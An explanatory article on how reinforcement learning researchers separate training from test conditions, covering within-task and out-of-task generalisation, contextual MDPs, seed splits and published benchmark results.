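# Measuring within-task and out-of-task generalisation in reinforcement learning

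## What does it mean for a reinforcement learning agent to generalise?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The agent receives a numerical score for what it tries, rather than being shown the right decision, and a learning algorithm adjusts it so that high scores become more frequent. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists applications in competitive games, robotics, power systems and healthcare, and more recently in fine-tuning large language models. In any branch of machine learning, a program generalises if it does well on cases that training did not include. This is hard to define in reinforcement learning because for a long time researchers had no agreed way of separating training cases from test cases.

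### A pole on a cart

One simple reinforcement learning task is to keep a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The pole is hinged to the top of the cart, which runs along a frictionless track. The program that pushes the cart is the agent. The cart, the pole, the track and the physics make up the environment.

The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page documents a software version of the task in which the state is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent has two actions, pushing the cart left or right, always with the same force. It receives a reward of 1 for every step. An episode is one attempt at the task. Each of the four numbers starts at a random value between −0.05 and 0.05, and the episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500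 steps. The return is the total reward collected in one episode, which here equals the number of steps.

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes. Pushing towards the side the pole leans to is a crude policy. Once trained, a neural network that takes in the four numbers and outputs a probability for each push is a better one. An environment step is one action by the agent and the environment's response, and it is the usual unit of training data. The sample code in the foundation's *Basic Usage* guide follows the typical pattern of resetting the environment once, then looping through steps until the episode is over.

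The mathematical form of such a task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Amy Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a tuple, M = (S, A, T, R, S₀, γ):

- S is the set of states, here every combination of the four numbers.
- A is the set of actions, left and right.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. On the cart the physics allows only one next state.
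- R(s, a) is the reward, here always 1.
- S₀ is the distribution of initial states, here the random draw between −0.05 and 0.05.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent's aim is to find a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Researchers use the discount factor in training but usually leave it out of the reported score. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out that researchers who test agents on Atari video games add up the undiscounted rewards, so the published score is not quite the quantity the agent was optimising.

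### A simulator has only one source of noise

Almost all of this research takes place in simulators. Amy Zhang and her co-authors observe that a simulator is a finite, unchanging piece of code that runs deterministically, and that its only noise comes from an initial random seed. A seed is the number that starts a pseudo-random number generator, and the same seed always yields the same sequence. The course notes *Introduction to Gym* reset the cart-pole task with seed 42 and get a position of 0.027, a velocity of −0.006, an angle of 0.036 (about two degrees) and an angular velocity of 0.020. Resetting with seed 42 again gives exactly the same start. Nothing after the reset is random, so the same pushes produce exactly the same episode.

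An agent trained only on seed 42 can keep the pole up by memorising a list of 500 pushes, without needing to observe the pole. The same list will probably fail on seed 43, because small differences grow quickly in an unstable system. More experience on seed 42 does not remove the problem. With two actions, the agent can produce as many as 2ᵗ different histories in t steps, so it can gather millions of environment steps that all begin from the same starting situation. Zhang and colleagues call memorisation inevitable when the seed is fixed and data are plentiful. That is a little strong, since a network trained on one seed may happen to learn a balancing rule that works on others. But the return on seed 42 is 500 in both cases, so we cannot tell from it whether the agent has learned such a rule or memorised the list.

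The original Atari console is deterministic by design, as Castro notes. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) examined an algorithm called the Brute, which exploits this determinism by searching for a good sequence of joystick actions and replaying it without using any input from the screen. Chiyuan Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) report in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the Brute had at one point beaten the best learning method on 45 of 55 games.

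### The measure that supervised learning already had

Supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with the right answers attached, has had a standard check against memorisation for decades. Let f be the learned function, x an input, y its correct label, and ℓ a loss that grows as f(x) gets further from y. With n training examples and m test examples, the generalisation error is

(1/m) Σ ℓ(f(x), y) over the test examples − (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x), y) over the training examples.

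Generalisation error is test loss minus training loss. If the loss is the share of mistakes, a program that misreads 1% of the handwritten digits it trained on and 9% of new ones has a generalisation error of 8 percentage points. Overfitting means that this error is large. The test loss estimates the expected loss over the whole distribution that the examples come from, which nobody can observe. The estimate is fair only if the test examples come from that same distribution and played no part in training.

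The formula needs separate training and test data, and it was not obvious what these should be in reinforcement learning. The answer depends largely on how the agent gets its experience. In offline learning, which older papers call batch reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset, typically a log of what another policy did, and cannot try actions that the log lacks. Researchers can split such a log into training and test sets much as they would split a set of images. Nouri and colleagues suggested a similar approach in 2009, using separate training and test trajectories to evaluate value estimates, but Chiyuan Zhang and his co-authors object that this leaves out how an agent selects actions and explores.

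In online learning, the agent learns while collecting fresh experience, and its actions affect what it sees next, so there is no fixed dataset to split into training and test sets. The formal problem has no separate test stage either, because the goal is to collect as much reward as possible while learning. Researchers therefore measure performance in the environment where the agent learned. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) describes it as common to report results on the same task a model trained on. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found the same practice on Atari and on MuJoCo, a physics simulator popular for robot-like tasks. In robotics, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that new episodes with the same kitchen, objects and camera setup do not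 establish generalisation beyond those conditions.

The term "generalisation" is confusing partly because it already had an older meaning. Kirk and his co-authors explain that in classical reinforcement learning it meant coping with new states within a single MDP. For example, an agent balancing a pole generalises in this sense if it has seen the pole tilted at three and five degrees and acts sensibly at four, even if it has only ever faced one starting situation.

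The field did measure speed of learning carefully. Sample complexity is the number of environment steps an algorithm needs to reach a given level of performance. Chen and colleagues give the stricter definition that theorists use, which is the minimum number of samples that guarantees, with high probability, an error below a chosen threshold. On Atari, the traditional budget is 200 million screen frames, or 50 million steps, because the software repeats each action for four frames. A later benchmark allows only 100,000 steps, and an algorithm that plays well within that budget has lower sample complexity than one that needs the larger budget. But a million steps count the same whether they come from one seed or a thousand.

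### From over-tuned algorithms to memorised mazes

In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011) gave an early warning about evaluation overfitting, which they define as doing well in an evaluation but not across the range of conditions it is supposed to represent. One form is data overfitting, familiar from supervised learning, in which a learned function fits one dataset too closely. They were more worried about environment overfitting, in which the learning algorithm itself fits one environment too closely. Its designer has chosen the learning rate, initial values and state representation to suit that environment, and the algorithm then does poorly in others for which it was intended. Their extreme case is Mountain Car, an old benchmark with a well-known solution. A designer could submit an "algorithm" that plays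 the optimal policy from the first step, and it would outscore every competitor that has to learn.

Their remedy was to score algorithms on many environments drawn at random from a stated distribution. In a helicopter task from the reinforcement learning competitions of the time, for example, the wind changed from trial to trial and the agent had to adapt as it flew. Because the agent keeps learning during such a test, the test exposes over-tuning by the designer but gives little evidence of whether a finished policy would cope with a new situation. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that tuning to single environments was still prominent, and argued that the field was in many ways back where it had started.

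Whiteson and his co-authors thought data overfitting was typically not a concern in online reinforcement learning, because a simulator supplies unlimited data and the evaluator can use fresh data every time. Their argument holds as long as each training episode also starts from a new random draw, because the agent then has no small collection to memorise. It fails when training repeats a limited set of levels and the policy is a neural network large enough to store them.

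Chiyuan Zhang and his co-authors tested that situation in April 2018. Their environment was a grid maze in which the agent collects objects with positive reward and avoids those with negative reward. The best possible return was always 2.1. Each level had a number, which was used as the random seed that determined its layout. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels and, throughout training, also ran the current policy on separate levels that were never used for learning. The table shows the returns on the simplest mazes, averaged over the three best agents in each condition, for a fully connected network and a convolutional one, which applies the same small filters across the whole image.

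| Training levels | Training return, both networks | Test return, fully connected | Test return, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

Judged by training return, all eight sets of agents are perfect. On new mazes they range from worse than useless to perfect.

A second experiment showed how much such agents can memorise. In each training level, the researchers flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability one half, and kept the flips constant for that level. An object's appearance then carried no information about its value, so an agent could score well only by remembering individual mazes. With 1,000 levels, the agents earned 2.0 out of 2.1 in training and slightly less than zero on the test levels. With 10,000 levels, they began to reach the limit of what they could memorise,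 and their training return fell to about 1.2.

These results also undercut the remedy then used for Atari, "sticky actions", which Machado and his co-authors had proposed. With sticky actions, the environment sometimes ignores the agent's choice and repeats the previous action. This defeats the Brute, because its memorised sequence immediately stops matching the game. But maze agents trained on ten levels still scored well on those levels with sticky actions, because a neural network that reads the screen can recover from a small disturbance in a maze it has memorised. The same agents failed on new levels. Chiyuan Zhang and his co-authors therefore recommended separate training and test sets even for noisy environments. They had tried one family of mazes and one learning algorithm, so their numbers may not carry over to other tasks, but the objection to judging an agent by its training return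 does not depend on those numbers.

Amy Zhang, Ballas and Pineau published a concurrent study in June 2018. They looked at tasks with continuous states, including cart-pole, where no agent can visit every possible starting state during training, and they too used different random seeds for training and testing. They also considered tests in which the simulator changes between training and evaluation. They defined within-task generalisation as performance on unseen instances drawn from the training distribution, and out-of-task generalisation as performance when the starting states, dynamics, observations or rewards come from a different distribution.

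## What makes a test situation the same task or a different one?

Amy Zhang and colleagues separate three cases in which a simulator can test generalisation:

- The agent trains on far less data than the simulator can produce.
- The random seed varies, so that episodes start in different states or unfold differently.
- The simulator itself comes from a random distribution, so its settings may differ between training and testing.

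One classification treats limited data and varied seeds as within-task generalisation, because the same simulator generates the training and test episodes. A changed simulator requires out-of-task generalisation, also called transfer. Limited data and varied seeds usually occur together, as in an experiment with ten training seeds and a hundred test seeds.

The line between the same simulator and a changed one is not always clear. In Reacher, a simulated arm with two links has to reach a goal point, and in Thrower, an agent has to throw a ball into a goal box. Each seed puts the goal in a new place, which changes the actions that earn reward. One could fairly call that a new reward function, but Zhang and her co-authors, who use both environments, count it as within-task.

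They count what looks like a smaller change as out-of-task when they multiply the initial state by a constant, which widens the range of starting states but leaves the physics and the reward unchanged. On the cart-pole, a multiplier of 2 would let the pole start up to about six degrees from upright instead of three. The wider range contains the old one, so some test starts could have come up in training. If each of the four state variables is drawn uniformly from a range twice as wide, one start in sixteen falls within the training range.

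### Two sets of contexts from one family

Kirk and colleagues offer a formalism that makes sense of these verdicts. A contextual MDP is a family of decision problems, one for each context, treated as a single object. The context is the seed, label or parameter vector that fixes one instance of an environment for a whole episode. They write the family as

M = (S′, A, O, R, T, C, φ, p(s′|c), p(c)).

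The actions A, rewards R and transitions T are familiar from the ordinary MDP. The other parts are:

- C is the set of contexts, and p(c) is the distribution over them.
- S′ is the set of underlying states, such as positions and velocities. A full state is a pair, (s′, c).
- p(s′|c) is the distribution of starting states in context c.
- O is the set of observations, and φ is the function that turns a full state into what the agent observes, which may or may not include the context.

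The context cannot change during an episode, so T gives zero probability to any step that would change it. The context can affect the starting state, the physics, the reward and the observations, but not the available actions. In a medical application, for example, the context could be the patient, since patients react differently to the same treatment.

A researcher then chooses a training set and a test set of contexts, C_train and C_test. Within each set, a context c has probability p(c)/Z, where Z is the total probability of the set under p, so the contexts keep their relative probabilities. The agent learns only on C_train, and its test score is its expected return over C_test.

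A test is within-task if C_train and C_test come from the same distribution, and out-of-task otherwise. In Reacher, the context is the goal position, and training and test goals are drawn at random from the same distribution, so the test is within-task. The multiplier changes the test distribution, which makes the test out-of-task even though someone watching might not notice the difference.

"One distribution" here means the distribution from which the researcher drew both the training set and the test set. In Procgen, a suite of games with automatically generated levels, the standard protocol is to train on 200 level seeds and test on the full range. This test is within-task because the 200 seeds are a random sample from the full range, even though training uses a uniform distribution over only those 200 seeds and testing uses one over all seeds.

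The formalism leaves out chance during an episode, which Zhang and her co-authors include by letting the seed vary the transitions as well as the starting state. Kirk and his co-authors assume that this randomness is always drawn anew, and they do not treat its seed as a context because nobody could control it in the real world.

Even when all contexts come from one distribution, a single policy may not be able to handle them all. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee et al., 2026) uses a version of cart-pole in which the context sets the pole's length and can reverse the effect of every action. A policy that has no memory and cannot observe the reversal will do badly in at least one context. A within-task test on this family therefore partly measures whether the agent can work out which context it is in.

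### Interpolation, combinatorial interpolation and extrapolation

When the context consists of numbers, researchers can describe in more detail how a test differs from training. Kirk and his co-authors give an example with two numbers, friction and gravity. In some training contexts, friction lies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity is fixed at 1. In the others, gravity lies between 0.5 and 1 while friction is fixed at 1. On a graph with friction on one axis and gravity on the other, the training contexts form two adjoining sides of a square.

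| Friction | Gravity | What training included | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | This combination | Interpolation |
| 1 | 1 | This combination | Interpolation |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | Both values, but never together | Combinatorial interpolation |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Both values, but never together | Combinatorial interpolation |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | The gravity value only | Extrapolation |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | Neither value | Extrapolation |

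Interpolation tests the agent inside the region that training covered. Combinatorial interpolation combines familiar values in new ways, and extrapolation uses at least one value outside the training range.

The survey also gives a geometric definition of combinatorial interpolation that conflicts with its own examples. Under that definition, the test context must lie in the convex hull of the training contexts, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. The training contexts here form two adjoining sides of a square, so their hull is a triangle containing only points where friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5. The point (0.8, 0.8) is inside, but the survey's two examples are outside because they add up to 1.4 and 1. The definition in the table is more useful, partly because it also works for factors with no natural order, such as colour schemes.

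In this example, new contexts drawn in the same way as the training contexts give a within-task test. Combinatorial interpolation and extrapolation are both out-of-task, because the training distribution never produces such contexts. Ordinary interpolation can also be out-of-task. If every test used friction 0.5 and gravity 1, each test context would lie in the training region, but the test distribution would be quite different from the training distribution. The labels also depend on the training set. If friction and gravity had varied independently in training, training would cover the whole square and (0.5, 0.5) would be ordinary interpolation.

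Kirk and his co-authors expect agents to find interpolation along an ordered factor easiest and extrapolation to a new value of an unordered factor hardest. They also expect a test to be harder when more factors fall outside the training range, and easier when that range was wide.

Whether a test context lies outside the training range can depend on how we describe it. In one experiment from *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (2025), a simulated robot has to run in a given direction, written as an angle from 0 to 2π. The agent trains on the lower part of the range and is tested on the higher part. The test angles are numerically larger than the training angles, but 2π is the same direction as 0, so the test directions form an arc with training directions at both ends. The experiment also shows that a change of goal is not always within-task, because the researchers split the range between training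 and testing, whereas in Reacher the goals came from one random draw.

### Why seeds alone are not enough

None of this is possible if a researcher can set only the seed. In what Kirk and his co-authors call a purely procedural environment, a generator takes the seed, makes many choices at once and returns a finished level. The level from seed 201 is no more like the level from seed 200 than like the one from seed 9,000, so training on low seeds and testing on high ones amounts to a random split. The researcher can decide only how many levels the agent trains on. For the same reason, the split by level number in Chiyuan Zhang's mazes could measure only within-task generalisation.

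A controlled out-of-task test changes only one factor, such as the number of enemies. In a purely procedural game, this would require labelling the generated levels or modifying the generator to expose its settings, and Kirk and his co-authors warn that either takes significant effort. Labels may not be enough, because levels with many enemies might also be longer or more cluttered, and we could not tell which difference caused a drop in the score. Researchers can always test the agent on another game, but that changes the rules, graphics and rewards together.

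The survey recommends environments that combine a generator with manual controls, such as Obstacle Tower, which generates its layouts but lets researchers control the visual features. Of the 55 environments the survey lists, 42 can vary the states and 29 the observations, but only 20 can vary the reward and 19 the dynamics. Redrawing or rearranging a simulated world is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics.

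### A new goal position or a new job

In *Meta-World*, Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) built a benchmark with both small and large changes of task. Its 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm include pushing a puck, opening a window and closing a drawer. They distinguish parametric variation, which numbers can describe, from non-parametric variation, which no continuous parameter captures. Moving the puck to a new position is parametric, while the difference between reaching for a puck and opening a window is non-parametric.

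In the benchmark's ML1 test, the agent trains on a single job with 50 random arrangements of the object and goal, and is tested on the same job with 50 others. In ML10 the agent trains on ten jobs and is tested on five different ones, while ML45 has 45 training jobs and five test jobs. *Hierarchical Transformers are Efficient Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2024) gives the example of an agent that trains on closing a drawer and has to open one in the test. Object and goal positions also vary in ML10 and ML45. Yu and his co-authors point out that an agent could otherwise tell a door from a drawer by memorising where each one stands.

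The results on ML10 depended a good deal on the algorithm. RL², which uses a network whose memory carries over between episodes, had an average success rate of 86.9% on the training jobs and 35.8% on the new ones. MAML, which looks for initial network weights that adapt quickly, scored 44.4% and 31.6%. The agent first gets some practice on each new job, so these are not zero-shot scores. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025), an update of the benchmark, allows ten practice episodes before the episodes that count. The score therefore depends both on what the agent learned in training and on how fast it learns the new job.

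ML1 seems to measure within-task generalisation, but whether ML10 does depends on how the task distribution is defined. In the original paper, Yu et al. assume throughout that training and test tasks come from the same distribution, including in ML10, so opening a drawer after learning to close one is within-task generalisation. McLean et al. define separate distributions for training and testing, which makes it out-of-task. Their definition fits the benchmark better because Yu et al. did not draw the five test tasks at random from a large population, and they deliberately chose training tasks that resembled them.

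Papers also use the word "task" inconsistently. Yu and his co-authors use it both for each of the 50 jobs and for one job with a particular arrangement of object and goal. *Curriculum reinforcement learning with measurable task representation learning* (2026) defines a task as an environment instance determined by one context. By that definition, every new context is a new task, so within-task generalisation to unseen contexts would be impossible. Zhang uses "task" to mean something closer to a whole distribution of contexts.

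Researchers still use these splits, but differences in setup change what they test. In *METTA* (2026), the agent cannot see the goal's coordinates in ML1 and has to find the goal by trial and error. In ML10 and ML45 it can see them, so it mainly has to work out which job it faces.

### States the agent could and could not have reached

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) classify test states by whether the agent could have encountered them during training, rather than by where the test contexts come from. They divide the states of one environment into three groups. On-policy states are those the trained agent visits when it follows its own policy. Off-policy states are those it does not visit but some other policy would reach from the same start. Unreachable states are valid states that no policy can reach from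 that start.

An agent does well on a group of states if, in every state of that group, its estimate of future reward is close to what its policy actually earns, and what it earns is close to the best possible. Witty et al. call this success repetition in on-policy states, interpolation in off-policy states, and extrapolation in unreachable states. Here, interpolation and extrapolation refer to what the agent could have visited, not to ranges of parameters as in the friction and gravity example.

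The argument for testing unreachable states is that an agent can master the reachable ones by memory. Suppose an agent learns a small grid world by filling in a table with one entry for each state and action. With enough exploration, it can visit every reachable state and learn the right action in each. It will then pass the tests for repetition and interpolation, although a table cannot generalise.

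Witty et al. tested this on Amidar, an Atari game in which the player moves along the lines of a grid, fills in segments and avoids five enemies. The original game always begins in the same position, so they wrote a version whose starting position they could edit. In one example, they filled in a single segment before play began, which put the player slightly closer to finishing the level, but the trained agent's reward fell to about a tenth of normal. When they filled in one to four segments, or started the player in a random place, the agent mostly stood still. The altered games were not much harder in themselves, since agents trained directly on them earned 77% of the normal reward with filled segments and 90% with random starting places.

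Later work combined reachability with the contextual MDP. In *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) trained agents on 40 starting situations in a grid world of four rooms joined by doorways. For a reachable test set, they changed only the agent's position and the direction it faced. For an unreachable set, they also changed the arrangement of the doorways, which no action can alter. Agents that explored for longer in training did better on both sets, though the longer exploration hardly changed their training return.

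Exploration helps with reachable states because the agent can practise in the states it will face. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024), in *Explore-Go*, concede that "generalisation" may not be the best word for this, because a policy that completely overfits to the reachable states would score perfectly. They explain the benefit for unreachable states with a cross-shaped grid. The agent starts at the end of one arm and has to move to the centre, and each of the four training contexts has its own starting arm and background colour. Along the shortest paths, the colour always predicts the right move, so an agent that sees little else may learn to go by colour and fail on a new background. If it also visits the other arms in every context, colour no longer reliably predicts the right move.

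Whether a test context is reachable is separate from whether it is in-distribution. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) stresses that its unreachable test contexts are still in-distribution, because they come from the same distribution as the training contexts. There are four combinations, since a context can be reachable or unreachable and, in either case, in-distribution or out-of-distribution.

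| | Reachable in training | Unreachable in training |
|---|---|---|
| **Same distribution (within-task)** | Four rooms: familiar doorways and goal, new agent position | Four rooms: new arrangement of doorways |
| **Different distribution (out-of-task)** | Cart-pole: the pole starts at five degrees after training starts below three | Amidar: one segment is already filled in |

The same paper also explains why it is hard to say whether a new goal changes the task or only the starting state. If the agent can observe everything in the context that affects the physics or the reward, we can rewrite the contextual MDP as an ordinary MDP in which the context determines only the starting state. A new goal position then becomes part of a new starting state. Both descriptions are mathematically correct, so we cannot choose between them from the environment alone.

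### Declaring the boundary before the test

The boundary between the same task and a different one is a modelling choice, and researchers should state it before they test. Otherwise they can too easily call a test within-task if the agent passes and out-of-task if it fails.

The choice of instances can change a study's conclusions. *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jayawardana, Tang et al., 2022) compared six methods of controlling traffic lights on 164 intersections from Salt Lake City. It measured average delay relative to a simple controller with fixed timings, so lower scores are better. IPPO, a reinforcement learning method, scored 0.84 on the single intersection used for its reported result. Over all 164 it scored 1.7, the worst of the six, and the two methods that don't use reinforcement learning beat the four that do. The study trained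 a separate model for each intersection, so it doesn't test whether one policy generalises. But it shows that a result on "traffic signal control" is hard to interpret without knowing which intersections were tested.

Papers use the labels "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" differently, so the labels alone don't establish whether a test is within-task or out-of-task. In *Learning to Adapt* (2026), a quadrotor drone trains on a few basic tasks, each described by a polynomial. The paper counts weighted mixtures of these tasks as in-distribution and higher-degree polynomials as out-of-distribution. Under the definition used here, both tests are out-of-task because the drone trains only on the basic tasks. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025) trains a racing agent on one set of contexts and holds out another as out-of-distribution. Whether this test is out-of-task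 depends on how the contexts were split, and a random split would make it within-task.

Benad and his co-authors describe their tests in more detail, stating the ranges for training, in-distribution tests and out-of-distribution tests in each environment. For each purpose they sample 20 contexts per environment, with no overlap. They also state that the agent does not observe the context and does not learn further during the test. Because the ranges are published, readers who draw the boundary elsewhere can relabel the results.

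## How is within-task generalisation measured?

Researchers measure within-task generalisation by splitting the random seeds into a training group and a test group and comparing the policy's average return on each. Zhang and colleagues argue that in a simulator this is the only way to separate training from testing, because noise enters only through the seed. Their formula is

E_G = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ R(sₜ, π(sₜ) | s₀ = s_train,i) − (1/M) Σᵢ Σₜ R(sₜ, π(sₜ) | s₀ = s_test,i).

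- N is the number of training seeds and M the number of test seeds.
- s_train,i is the starting state that training seed i produces, and s_test,i is the starting state that test seed i produces.
- t counts the steps of an episode, from 1 to its length T.
- sₜ is the state at step t, π(sₜ) is the action that the policy chooses there, and R is the reward for it.

The inner sum, over t, is the return of one episode. The outer sums average these returns over the seeds in each group, so E_G, the generalisation gap, is the mean training return minus the mean test return. The supervised formula has the two terms in the opposite order because a loss should be low and a return high. In both cases, a positive gap means the program does worse on new instances.

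Suppose an agent trains on cart-pole with two seeds, each of which sets a starting state. Its final policy keeps the pole up for 500 steps from one training start and 480 from the other, a mean of 490. From four test starts, it lasts 500, 310, 270 and 120 steps, a mean of 300. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two means, 190 steps, even though the policy was perfect from one of the test starts.

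Four test seeds would be too few in practice, and Zhang and her co-authors always use M = 100. Even then, if an agent wins 80% of all possible levels of a game, its success rate on 100 random levels has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, so a gap of 3 points could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 test levels, the standard error falls to 0.4 points.

The full procedure is as follows:

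1. Set aside 100 seeds for testing.
2. Choose N other seeds for training, and start every training episode from one of them.
3. Train the agent for a fixed number of episodes or steps.
4. At intervals, run the current policy on both groups of seeds. The agent must not learn from the test episodes, or they would become training data.
5. Subtract the mean test return from the mean training return.
6. Repeat the experiment with fresh agents, then with other values of N from 1 to 100.

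Zhang and her co-authors average over five runs for each value of N. Many papers also call these repeat runs "seeds", because each has its own random initial network weights. A result "over five seeds" usually means five repeats of the experiment, and the agent may have trained on any number of starting situations.

The last step turns a single gap into a curve, which shows roughly how many starting situations an algorithm needs before it can handle new ones (its context-efficiency).

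### A handful of starting states can be enough

Zhang and colleagues first tried the method on small control tasks, including Acrobot and the cart-pole. Acrobot is two rods hanging end to end, with a motor only in the joint between them. The agent can apply torque in either direction or none, and has to swing the free end at least one rod's length above the pivot. In one version, the agent receives six numbers describing the angles and speeds of the rods. In another, it receives several consecutive images, from which it can work out the speeds. For both Acrobot and the cart-pole, the researchers used Double DQN, an algorithm that estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate.

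Agents overfitted on both versions of Acrobot when there were few training seeds, but about ten seeds were enough for them to generalise well. On cart-pole, agents did not overfit when given the usual four numbers as input, but clearly did when given images.

For Reacher and Thrower, where each seed sets a new goal position, the researchers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly and limits the size of each change. The Reacher policy generalised well. The Thrower policy overfitted when trained on one or two seeds, but with five or more it could also throw to goals it had not trained on.

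The paper plots the gaps as curves. It also gives numbers for the mean return over the test seeds, which is the second term of the formula. Returns are comparable only within a column, and higher is better, so −50 beats −99.

| Training seeds | Acrobot, numbers | Acrobot, images | Cart-pole, numbers | Cart-pole, images | Reacher | Thrower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −130.4 | −128.1 | 89.7 | 19.4 | −11.3 | −99.1 |
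| 2 | −118.7 | −109.8 | 131.3 | 20.3 | −27.2 | −74.4 |
| 5 | −95.0 | −87.2 | 105.7 | 22.5 | −13.8 | −52.3 |
| 10 | −100.6 | −96.8 | 145.5 | 16.4 | −11.8 | −52.7 |
| 100 | −107.5 | −83.6 | 122.4 | 21.7 | −11.4 | −49.8 |

Thrower has the clearest pattern. Going from one seed to five nearly halves the penalty, and going from five to 100 reduces it very little further. The other columns are noisier. Reacher agents trained on two seeds did much worse than those trained on one, probably because there were few runs. For the same reason, "about ten" for Acrobot is a rough estimate.

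The cart-pole agents that worked from images lasted only about 20 steps on the test seeds, no matter how many seeds they had trained on, which is about as long as an agent lasts by pushing at random. If the gap between their training and test performance shrank as the number of training seeds grew, it must have been mainly because they did worse in training.

### The number of seeds grows with the task

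Zhang and colleagues built ThrowerMulti to test whether a more complex task needs more training seeds. It has five goal boxes in random places instead of one. The state includes a label for the correct box, and the agent earns nothing for hitting the others. Agents still overfitted with 100 training seeds, and their test returns varied much more than in the original Thrower.

This change adds the label as a new variable and also varies the positions of four more boxes from seed to seed, so it adds more than the single free variable the paper describes. An agent with 100 training seeds therefore sees a much sparser sample of the possible situations than it would in Thrower.

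With one training seed, test return in ThrowerMulti rose slightly at first and then fell. The agent seems to have learned something simple that helped a little in every situation, then lost it as it adapted to the one situation it trained on. Training return alone would not have revealed this, so the procedure tests the policy at intervals and not only at the end.

All of these situations come from short computer programs. To test agents on something less regular, the researchers built a task from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). The agent starts at the centre of a hidden image. Each move left, right, up or down uncovers a square window, five pixels wide for the digits and ten for the photographs, and the agent then guesses what the image shows. A correct guess ends the episode with a reward of 1, and the agent fails if it has not guessed correctly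 after 100 steps. The number of training seeds is the number of different training images.

A gap remained even with 10,000 training images, and it was larger than for a comparison agent that saw the whole image before it guessed. Zhang and her co-authors attributed the difference to the many partly hidden versions of each image, which give the agent more to overfit to. The result contrasts sharply with Thrower's five seeds. A weakness of Zhang's task is that an agent could collect the reward by naming all ten classes in turn, since the only penalty described for a wrong guess is lost time.

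A follow-up, *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wu and Pineau, 2018), changed the rules so that each wrong guess reduces the reward by 0.1 and the episode ends after 20 steps. It also kept the training and test sets that came with the image collections, which makes the measurement easier for others to repeat. Using natural data does not guarantee separate training and test sets, however. The same paper also put videos of driving behind Atari games, and it drew the backgrounds for training and testing from the same 840 videos.

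They also found that policies for several simulated robots in MuJoCo ignored their observations and produced a sequence of movements that worked. A small gap on such a task may mean only that the starting states are so similar that one sequence works for all of them.

### Does learning a model of the environment help?

A model-based agent learns to predict the effects of its actions, whereas a model-free agent learns only which actions lead to high reward. Some researchers had claimed that learning to predict in this way makes agents more robust. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding two outputs to their networks, which predicted the next state and the reward. Generalisation got worse, with a generalisation gap appearing on Reacher, which previously had none, and the gap on Thrower growing. They concluded that with few training seeds, learning the dynamics worsens the existing bias in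 the data.

Later evidence suggests the opposite, at least with more varied training. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) compared MuZero, which learns a model and uses it to plan ahead, with a model-free agent that was otherwise as similar as possible. Both trained on 500 levels of each Procgen game. On a scale where 0 is a trivial score and 1 is roughly the maximum, MuZero scored 0.50 on unseen levels and the model-free agent 0.36. Adding a model to the model-free agent without letting it plan raised its score to 0.45, so planning accounts for only part of the difference.

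The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because they used different algorithms and environments, and Anand and his co-authors compared test scores rather than gaps. The number of training situations may also matter. When they gave MuZero an extra training objective, such as predicting its own future internal states, its score with 500 levels rose from 0.50 to as much as 0.64. Extra objectives of this kind barely helped with ten levels, so testing a method with only ten training levels can miss a benefit that appears with several hundred.

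### Training on random rewards

A gap shows that an agent does worse on new seeds, but doesn't measure how much the agent can memorise. Zhang and colleagues adapted a test from supervised learning in which researchers replace the correct labels with random ones. A network that still fits the training set must have memorised it, because random labels have no pattern to learn.

In their version, the reward is random. They divide the range of one state variable (the pole's angle in the cart-pole task) into k equal bins, usually three. For each bin, with probability p, the simulator multiplies every reward in that bin by a number β, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The multipliers stay the same for a given seed but differ between seeds. They train the agent on the altered rewards and evaluate it on the original ones.

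For example, suppose p = 1 and seed 42 has multipliers of 0.8 when the pole leans left, −0.5 when it is nearly upright and 0.3 when it leans right. An agent trained only on seed 42 gets the most reward by keeping the pole tilted to the left. This habit doesn't help on seed 43, because the multipliers are different.

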